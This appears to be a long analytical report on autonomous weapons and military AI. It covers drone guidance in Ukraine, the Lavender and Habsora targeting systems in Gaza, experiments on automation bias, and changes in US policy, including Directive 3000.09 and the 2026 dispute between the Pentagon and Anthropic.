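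To get around jamming, Russia began in 2024 to use large numbers of drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, and Ukraine followed. Jammers cannot block signals sent through the cable, so the pilot can see and steer until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but its success shows that jamming does not by itself force an army to hand decisions to a machine.

The other answer was software that steers the drone over the last stretch of the flight, typically a few hundred metres. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and the drone follows it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Her estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and the 10–20 percent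 describes difficult conditions.

Ukraine's government bought about 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, well under one percent of all the drones it bought that year. Numbers then grew quickly. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year.

With last-stretch guidance, a person still chooses the target, but once the link is gone, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank or the software jumps to a different vehicle. Meaningful human control includes the ability to stop an attack, so part of that control is lost for the final seconds. The pilot of an ordinary drone cannot stop the attack either when the link is jammed, but that drone usually crashes without hitting anything.

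Some systems are said to go further and find their own targets. The evidence for them is much thinner:

- **Kub and Lancet (Russia).** The manufacturer advertised that the Kub could find targets by comparing them with stored images. Both drones have seen wide use in Ukraine, but use of the drone does not prove use of that feature.
- **Saker Scout (Ukraine).** In October 2023 its developers told New Scientist that the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had attacked without human involvement on a small scale. Nobody outside confirmed the attacks.
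- **V2U (Russia).** In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that this drone could search for and select targets using an onboard computer. Wreckage can show what hardware a drone carried, but it is weaker evidence of who chose the target.

An attack by Ukraine's security service in June 2025 was a case in between. The service smuggled drones close to Russian air bases and used them to attack the bombers parked there. By the service's account, drones that lost contact with their pilots followed planned routes and used AI to finish the attack. People had chosen the bases and the type of aircraft in advance, which left few choices to the software.

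Bondar concluded in 2025 that fully autonomous weapons were not yet in regular use on the battlefield. More than a year later, a former US Army platoon leader still described removing people from decisions to kill as a growing temptation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) warns that ground robots are moving closer to the fighting and that armies may soon let them make decisions to kill there.

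### The case for these steps

A warship's crew cannot assess each missile in a large salvo, and the ship may sink if they try. Hawley, who has warned about Patriot for decades, still thinks some attacks clearly require a near-autonomous defence. Hawley adds that operators who trust the machine too little can also be dangerous, because they slow it down when speed matters most. An essay in War on the Rocks cites ship defences as a case where a human in the loop makes the system work worse, and argues that control is sometimes an illusion that distracts from better ways to make weapons safe.

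Jamming is a different reason to give drones autonomy. When drones fail four times out of five, a country fighting an invasion has to expose more pilots near the front and use more drones on each target. But jamming justifies only as much autonomy as is needed to overcome it, and a drone that can follow a target marked by a pilot solves most of the problem. Letting drones search for new targets mainly saves labour and allows a few operators to cover a larger area. These are military advantages, but the country's survival doesn't depend on them in the same way.

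Machines might also make fewer mistakes than people. The United States has told other governments that autonomous functions could make it easier to obey the laws of war by making attacks more precise. Bode and Huelss call this speculative, especially in cities. The Vincennes case is some evidence for the US claim, because the ship's computer had the right altitude and the frightened crew got it wrong. The Patriot case is some evidence against it, since the operators trusted a computer that had misidentified the aircraft.

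In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised an attack after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. The attack hit the wrong place and wounded two American soldiers. Ramos thinks software might have spotted the contradictions that day. Ramos would accept autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, but in close combat on the ground wants machines only to inform the decision, because a figure in a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot.

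That division fits the record better than a general verdict for or against automation. Safeguard's automatic mode was reasonable at the edge of space, became dangerous when the Army moved it into crowded skies, and would have a far harder task on a street. Each move can look like the reuse of a proven technology, but the technology was proven in the simpler environment it came from.

### The five signs

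Here the limit is the older practice that a person identifies and chooses each target.

| Sign | Air defences since about 1980 | Armed drones since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| How often armed forces crossed the limit | Routinely in automatic mode, mostly against missiles | Several claims of drones choosing their own targets, none firmly proven |
| How they justified it | By the speed and number of incoming missiles | By jamming and military need; the Kargu-2's maker denied it |
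| Whether others objected | Mainly specialists and official inquiries, after accidents | Many governments want a treaty, but few protested over particular attacks |
| What written rules required | A human decision, in US law, which left the term undefined | No binding international rule specifically on autonomous weapons |
| What crossing it cost | Patriot units lost their authority to fire | Almost nothing |

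In air defence, the older practice has eroded for one kind of target, for good military reasons, though it partly recovered after 2003. It is too early to say the same of drones. The documented change in Ukraine is that pilots increasingly give up the ability to stop an attack, while people still appear to choose most of the targets.

The justifications for autonomous attacks may be changing faster than the practice. In 2021 a Turkish manufacturer denied that its drone had attacked people on its own. Two years later a Ukrainian manufacturer volunteered to a reporter that its drones had done so, which suggests it did not see such an attack as something to hide. However, the Ukrainian company was in a very different position because its country was fighting off an invasion, and two statements don't establish a trend.

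## AI-generated target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel used software to help pick targets, whereas in Ukraine a drone pilot usually picks the target and software helps to hit it. The programs used in Gaza were decision-support systems, so people formally approved the attacks, which aircraft carried out with ordinary bombs. The dispute is over how much those people still did.

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published the first detailed account, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, in November 2023. The site had interviewed current and former intelligence personnel. They spoke anonymously, as have nearly all the soldiers who described these systems later, because Israel makes it a crime to discuss military technology without permission. The Israeli military has published its own account and denies the most serious claims.

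### From data to score to proposed target

Israeli intelligence had long kept a "target bank", a list of exact locations to attack in a war. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, according to a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve the entry. The process was slow. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the armed forces, said staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and a new AI system produced 100 a day during the short 2021 war.

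That system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), mainly suggests buildings or other sites that an armed group may be using, based on satellite images, intercepted communications and other data. One of the algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. An analyst examines each suggestion, and a senior officer decides whether to add it to the target bank.

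Lavender is a program that proposes people as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the program learned the habits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for the same habits among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100, and officers chose the score above which they would treat someone as a suspected militant. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, could raise a person's score. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked person came home. The officer then put the house forward for bombing, subject to a check on how many civilians the attack would probably kill.

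A high score means only that someone resembles known militants. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone a militant had once owned. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" had included civil defence workers, which would have trained the program to flag these workers' ordinary communications as suspicious. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the military was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

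### The allegations and the military's answer

According to the officers, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people.

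A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine identifies only as B., described spending about 20 seconds on each name, checking that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could catch only women listed by mistake, so if a militant had given his phone to his brother, the brother would pass.

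Lavender marked 37,000 people, so a 10 percent error rate would mean that 3,700 were marked by mistake. The number wrongly killed could be different, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked. The error rate also depended on the score that officers required. B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that looser definitions of a Hamas operative brought in more police and civil defence staff. The share of mistakes was probably higher at those times than in the sample.

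Two of the officers said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. One said it authorised the deaths of about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, in October 2023.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) calls the central claims "completely false". Its statement from June 2024, last updated in October 2026, describes Habsora as a tool that points analysts towards objects worth studying, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack (IDF, 2024). Under IDF rules, an analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide on the strike. The commander must also weigh the expected civilian harm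 separately for each attack, which would rule out a fixed number.

Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers were describing what their units did in the first weeks of the war, so both accounts could be partly right. But the military also told +972 Magazine that it examines each target individually, which contradicts B.'s account.

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people and found that practice varied more. Reviewing a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. When the war began, the army started requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

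*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this investigation in concluding that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were likely incorrect. That conclusion goes further than the investigation, which partly confirms the check on the target's sex. Twenty seconds was probably one officer's experience, near the short end of a wide range of review times. The number of approvals made that quickly matters more than whether any were, but it is unknown.

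### What the software did and what commanders changed

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took hostages. Within hours the Israeli military loosened its rules of engagement. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, found that mid-ranking officers gained the authority to attack a wide range of targets even if up to 20 civilians might die. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to Country News, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had kept to the law. The change of rules is therefore much better established than the details of how officers used Lavender.

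The older limit had already moved several times. In 2002 a one-ton bomb killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehade along with his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, and caused an uproar in Israel and abroad. The next year, partly because of that precedent, the air force used a much smaller bomb against a meeting of Hamas leaders, who escaped. In the war of 2008–09 Israel began hitting the family homes of senior Hamas members, after warning the people inside. According to +972 Magazine, attacks on family homes killed 606 Palestinians in 2014. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told The Washington Post that the accepted ratio that year was one civilian for a high-level militant. That ratio is hard to reconcile with so many deaths, so the limit may have been weaker in practice than on paper even before the new software arrived.

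The reports describe a division of labour in which the software supplied information and people set the rules for using it.

| Step | What the software reportedly did | What people reportedly decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to attack | Scored people by their resemblance to known militants | To include every rank of Hamas's military wing, and where to set the threshold |
| Checking the choice | Supplied a name and a score | To require less human intelligence, and sometimes none |
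| Timing the attack | Signalled when a person came home | To attack people at home, often at night with their families |
| Choosing a weapon | Nothing | To use cheaper unguided bombs on junior militants |
| Limiting civilian deaths | Estimated how many people were in a building | How many deaths to accept |

Commanders could have used the same lists with the old standard of evidence and a much lower limit on civilian deaths. B. recalled that after the first week the army cut the limit for a junior militant from 15 civilians to five, which made it very hard to bomb a man whose whole family was at home, and later raised it again. The software stayed the same throughout. The army also applied the loosened rules to people it could identify without the software, such as the Hamas commander Nofal.

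But the army could act on its decision to attack junior members wherever they lived only if it knew who they were, and before the war Israel did not routinely track them. In 2014 and 2021 the air force hit 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of worthwhile ones within a few weeks. In the first 35 days of the new war it attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. A shortage of targets, rather than a norm of restraint, had limited the earlier bombing, but that limit still protected people. Automation removed it just as commanders were relaxing the rules that might have replaced it.

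### How an approval loses its content

Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's main signals intelligence unit, had written a book under a pen name about the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Finding targets is much easier to speed up with software than approving them is. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows what happens as a result.

Suppose 30 reviewers each work eight hours a day, for a total of 240 hours, and a careful review takes four hours. Suppose also that ten percent of the proposed targets are wrong. Shorter reviews catch a smaller share of these mistakes.

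| Targets proposed per day | Time for each | Wrong targets proposed | Caught in review | Approved by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 hours | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 240 | 1 hour | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,440 | 10 minutes | 144 | 12 | 132 |

A person approves every target in all three rows, and the procedure looks the same from outside. To keep the four-hour review for 1,440 targets, the army would need 720 reviewers. It could also attack only the 60 targets its staff had time to check. Shortening the review is therefore a choice, even if it looks like a consequence of the technology. In Gaza, according to B., superiors instead demanded more targets.

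Reviewers would also get little sign that anything had gone wrong. With a list that is 90 percent accurate, someone who approves every name without looking is right nine times out of ten. B. said officers checked the system's results at first but stopped after it had mostly proved correct.

The loss can also happen further up. Senior commanders read intelligence reports that did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, former officials told The Washington Post. In another case, a soldier's unit had to estimate how many civilians remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower by the number of people who were supposed to live in the district. If the result was 25 percent or less, the building showed green and could go to a commander for a decision. The formula missed children without phones and anyone whose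 battery was flat, so even a commander who considered the case carefully could be relying on a wrong estimate.

Some of the officers defended the system. One argued that in war there is no time to build a full case against every junior militant, so the army had to accept the errors. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s argument deserves some weight, because grief and anger do distort judgement and the military maintains that its tools reduce mistakes. But neither the officers nor the military gave an error rate for the older, slower process, so there is nothing to compare the system's 10 percent error rate with. The one internal audit that The Washington Post describes in detail found a language program less accurate than a human officer.

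An officer with 20 seconds to review a target has no information that would give a reason to refuse it, so the formal power to refuse means almost nothing. Hawley had made the same complaint about officials who counted the presence of a "warm body" at a Patriot console as a human decision.

### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it is the better guide. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both in 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia.

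The participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

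People who could switch did so 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance of switching rose from 19 percent among people least familiar with the technology to a peak of 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. Switching wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right.

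In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

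The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but the experiment did not test this. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is harder to interpret because participants may have kept their first answer out of confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the machine.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they heard that the source of the advice had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they heard that it was still in testing. Trusting a tested source more is sensible if the testing was good. But the result also suggests that a lot could depend on a single check like the one that reportedly cleared Lavender for wide use, especially if officers later lower the threshold used in that check.

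The cadets' good results are still only weak evidence of how officers perform in a real targeting room. The cadets had the evidence in front of them and formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's answer, whereas the officers in Gaza reportedly started from the machine's answer and often did not look at the evidence. The cadets also made ten decisions about drawings of aircraft, while B. made dozens about people every day.

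Automation bias may not be the main problem. B. knew Lavender's error rate and approved the names because the policy allowed that rate. Kahn and colleagues make the general point that if an organisation tells staff in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than they should, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the operator's psychology. In that case, teaching officers about bias would do little. The research Kahn and colleagues review supports making people verify a system's output independently, which the Israeli rules already require on paper.

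### How others reacted

In its genocide case against Israel in The Hague, South Africa questions whether software made crucial decisions about what to bomb, The Washington Post reports. The United States, Israel's main arms supplier, had more immediate influence. Officers told +972 Magazine that by April 2024 the army had stopped selecting junior militants in bulk as targets for attacks on homes, partly because of American pressure. They also gave practical reasons. Most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed, and with almost everyone displaced, the software could no longer link people to addresses. One officer said the attacks on junior militants had ended after a week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The army continued to risk large numbers of civilian deaths to kill senior commanders.

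Diplomats working on autonomous weapons have responded to the broader problem in a provisional UN text of May 2025. The text, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Such a rule could improve training and design, but it would not stop a commander from deciding that a quick check is enough.

None of these investigations or studies identifies a later military that cited Israel's practice to justify its own. Steven Feldstein, who studies AI in war at the Carnegie Endowment, called Gaza "a forerunner of a broader shift", but that prediction is not evidence that other armies are copying Israel. The American military used its Maven system to speed up targeting in Iran in 2026, but Maven grew out of the Pentagon's own programme, and American units were using it before the war in Gaza. The two countries had also exchanged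 ideas earlier. Sariel wrote his book on AI during a year at the National Defense University in Washington, where a professor shared the view that Israel should move ahead of its more cautious allies.

### The five signs

Two limits were at stake in Gaza, and the evidence for them differs.

| Sign | Independent checking of each target | Low limits on expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| How often forces crossed the limit | Often in the first weeks, according to officers; the military denies it | Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* counts 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people |
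| How they justified it | By lack of time and the 90 percent result | By the attack of 7 October and Hamas's presence among civilians |
| Whether others objected | Human rights groups and South Africa | The same critics, and some of the officers themselves |
| What written rules required | An analyst's own examination, then and now | A separate judgement for each strike, though new orders raised the accepted number |
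| What a breach cost | No penalty that these accounts report | No penalty that these accounts report |

The limit on civilian deaths clearly loosened, and because the change came from the top, it went well beyond a few units. It is less certain that human checking eroded, because the case depends on anonymous testimony that two separate investigations only partly support, and most of that testimony covers the opening weeks of one war. Evidence of a lasting loss would come from how Israeli officers check targets the next time their software lists more names than they can review.

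## Government and company rules on military AI, 2012 to 2026

Israel keeps most of its targeting rules secret, but the United States has published its policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, so outsiders can compare the wording as the technology changes. Some AI companies also refuse to sell their products for certain military uses. In 2026 the American government set out to rewrite its policy and remove the companies' restrictions.

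### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons from design to use in combat. It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define that phrase.

Much depends on whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon is still autonomous if its operator can override it. Any target group that an operator selects for a semi-autonomous weapon must be specific, and a general class of targets or a single model of tank is too broad. A drone that hunts for any tank of a given model therefore counts as autonomous, however well it recognises the model.

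How troops use a weapon can also decide its category. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive classifies them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons, first before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that its makers have planned or carried out realistic tests. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must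 stop or ask its operator for instructions. If the armed forces later substantially change the algorithms, the targets or the setting, the weapon needs a new review.

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or very large attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people
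- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, on the same condition
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Phalanx and Patriot fit the second exemption. For any other weapon, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in the AGORA database of AI laws, would require the defence secretary to give notice of such waivers.

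The directive has never required a human in the loop for every weapon, and it includes a review procedure for weapons that attack without a person's approval. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who overstated the directive's requirements, saying that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover a program that only proposes targets, as Lavender did.

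### How the text changed in 2023

The 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that attacks "without further intervention by a human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 2023 version dropped the word "human" without changing the meaning, because it defines an operator as a person.

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study on automation bias and aircraft recognition, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the update at the time. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes him as calling the update "not a major policy change" and saying that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24. The update added a flowchart, a working group to help the senior reviewers, and the AI ethics principles the Pentagon had adopted in 2020.

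The update also widened the exemptions, adding one for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any attack by a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defense. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fire at them without senior approval as long as it did not target people, although tanks usually have people inside.

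The update also extended the exemption for defending bases to networked weapons some distance away. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could fire even if the network failed and nobody was watching. This conclusion is debatable because the exemption applies only to weapons designed so that an operator can stop them, but the text does not cover what should happen when the link breaks.

The new rules were longer, but they did not make autonomous weapons harder to build. Klare (2023), an arms control specialist, thought they were meant to make the weapons easier to field by clarifying the review process. Under the old rules, officials could not easily tell how to start a review or whom to ask. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said the new policy was "not a policy of self-restraint."

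The review may have had little practical effect. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no programme had been autonomous and lethal enough to need review, or the deputy secretary had granted waivers. The first review comes after research and field experiments, and the most autonomous American projects had not moved past that early work in 2023.

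The Pentagon then stopped saying whether any weapon had gone through the main safeguard. In January 2023 it told campaigners that it could not discuss specific weapons, and it gave DefenseScoop (2023) the same reply that September. Outsiders know that the safeguard went unused for its first seven years, but not whether it has been used since.

### What AI companies refused to do, from 2018 to 2025

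In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which at the time used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons or for other technology whose main purpose is to injure people. It removed that promise from its published principles in February 2025, and its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

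Until January 2024, OpenAI banned all use of its products for "military and warfare". It then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. The company wanted to allow work such as cybersecurity research with the Pentagon. That aim was reasonable, but the old rule was a bright line, like "no gas" in war. Under the new rule, someone has to decide whether software that sorts intelligence or plans supply routes contributes to harm.

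Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, accepted military work. Claude was the first commercial language model that the government authorised for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. By early 2026 the company was insisting on only two limits, against fully autonomous weapons and against mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic was the company with the reputation for being strict in 2026, but the standard had loosened a lot since 2018, when Google made a promise that would have ruled out much of what Anthropic accepted.

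### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This gives the military a great deal of freedom because the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the steps leading to an attack, according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive.

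Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its two limits. The administration cancelled the company's federal contracts, began switching to other suppliers and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Arms Control Association calls these steps unprecedented. Breaking Defense traces the dispute to Anthropic's questions about the reported use of Claude in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran.

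Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose human targets without a person involved, and that mass surveillance at home would threaten basic liberties. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to do either, and that the law and the chain of command, not a supplier, should decide how soldiers use their equipment. The second argument was strong, because voters did not choose Anthropic's executives and an army cannot easily plan around a tool that its maker might restrict during a war.

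But that argument is a better reason to buy from another company than to apply the "supply chain risk" label, which is meant to keep out suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage. If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, the two limits would have barely restricted it in practice, so the dispute was mostly about who had the right to set them.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two lawsuits. Hoodline (2026), citing CBS News, reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked both the designation and the order that had stopped agencies from using Anthropic's products. The legal fight was still going on in June. During the dispute, the National Security Agency reportedly kept using Claude Mythos, one of the company's newer models.

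OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In April Google signed a classified contract for "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports summarised in an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Under the contract, the military should not use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate" human supervision and control. Like the directive, the contract leaves open what counts as appropriate. According to the Fudan analysis, having several suppliers weakens each one's power to enforce its own rules, because the military can move work to the model with the fewest restrictions.

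### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Targeting software was becoming a permanent part of the American military. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that in March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, gave Maven stable funding as a "program of record". Every regional command already used the system, which by then did far more than analyse drone footage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an army exercise in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people in 2003.

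In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how all its services choose and attack targets. It did not publish the text, but in June Bloomberg reported on internal documents it had seen. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises that report. Under the existing rules a person starts each action, but under the new doctrine AI would start some steps with a person supervising.

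Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the doctrine's key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and concludes that the human's role moves from starting strikes to watching them. The quoted phrase doesn't establish this, because targeting has many steps and an "action" could be an attack, sending a drone to take a second look, or proposing a weapon for a target that someone has already approved. The doctrine reportedly also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

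A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own and commanders still make every decision to use force. This can be true even if AI starts most of the steps before that decision. A commander who approves the final step would then depend on choices no person had made, much as Israeli commanders depended on estimates built from mobile phone counts.

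The Joint Staff said the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from recent operations, so it was probably more than a reaction to the quarrel with Anthropic. The most recent public edition dates from 2018, which leaves outsiders little chance to object to later changes. They would have had as little chance in 1941, when Admiral Stark changed the meaning of "strategical areas" in documents the public could not read.

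### NSPM-11 and the overdue directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, replacing President Biden's memorandum on the same subject. It requires military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also gives Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon must then review every year.

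Much of the rest of the memorandum reads like a response to Anthropic. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense there was "no other interpretation". Contracts must ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. Shanahan thought that if the government lost in court, it could use the memorandum to cancel Anthropic's contracts again. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, thought that was unlikely to work and saw the memorandum as reflecting a broader worry about depending on one supplier.

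The memorandum requires that AI systems be tested and controllable, and that commanders remain accountable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". Under this definition, a human must be able to supervise the system and intervene (on the loop), but does not have to approve each action (in the loop). The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, when it criticizes America's rivals for neglecting it.

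EPIC (2026), a privacy group, wrote that the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties while most of its content works against them. Writing for a policy group, Rocco welcomed it in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* as a way to modernise defence institutions. Shanahan saw no dramatic break with the past and thought 90 days was long enough for modest changes to the directive, but warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

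Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former marine, objected to the deadline. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that Gallego asked Hegseth how the new text would protect American troops from friendly fire, a real danger given that Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Gallego (2026) also argued that if a hastily fielded weapon killed people in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces, so an enemy would have a reason to trick the weapon into killing people there.

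The 90 days ended on 3 September, and by early December no new version of the directive was public. It may be late, or the Pentagon may have approved it without an announcement, as it did with the targeting doctrine. A secret directive would be a loss whatever its contents, because outsiders have been able to read and criticise this policy for fourteen years. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write parts of the 2023 text into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

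### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities", powers that normally belong to a service such as the Army or Navy. Hegseth said Ukraine had shown that armed forces need a system built to adapt quickly, one that links soldiers directly with engineers and companies. Each service will also set up its own part of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

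*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star commander is to be nominated by 7 January 2027, and the command is to be working in a basic form by 1 October. A new command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

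The command's name sounds more radical than its approved mission, which is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and keep them in supply. Many of those will be drones flown by human pilots. The mission doesn't specify how autonomous the systems should be, so a command that flew only remote-controlled drones could fulfil it.

The command still matters for the limit on autonomous weapons because its officers' careers and budgets will depend on autonomous systems. Under the 2023 directive, its commander could not approve an autonomous weapon, because only senior officials responsible for the whole department had that power. The rewritten directive could give some of it to the people ordered to field the weapons quickly.

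### Britain and other NATO allies

American allies use similarly flexible words. British policy since 2022 has rejected weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement", and the government has said that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. But the policy accepts that people can exercise control by supervising a weapon as it operates or by setting its limits in advance, and it does not require a person to approve every attack. British forces could therefore stop asking for that approval without necessarily breaking the policy, though the public might think they had.

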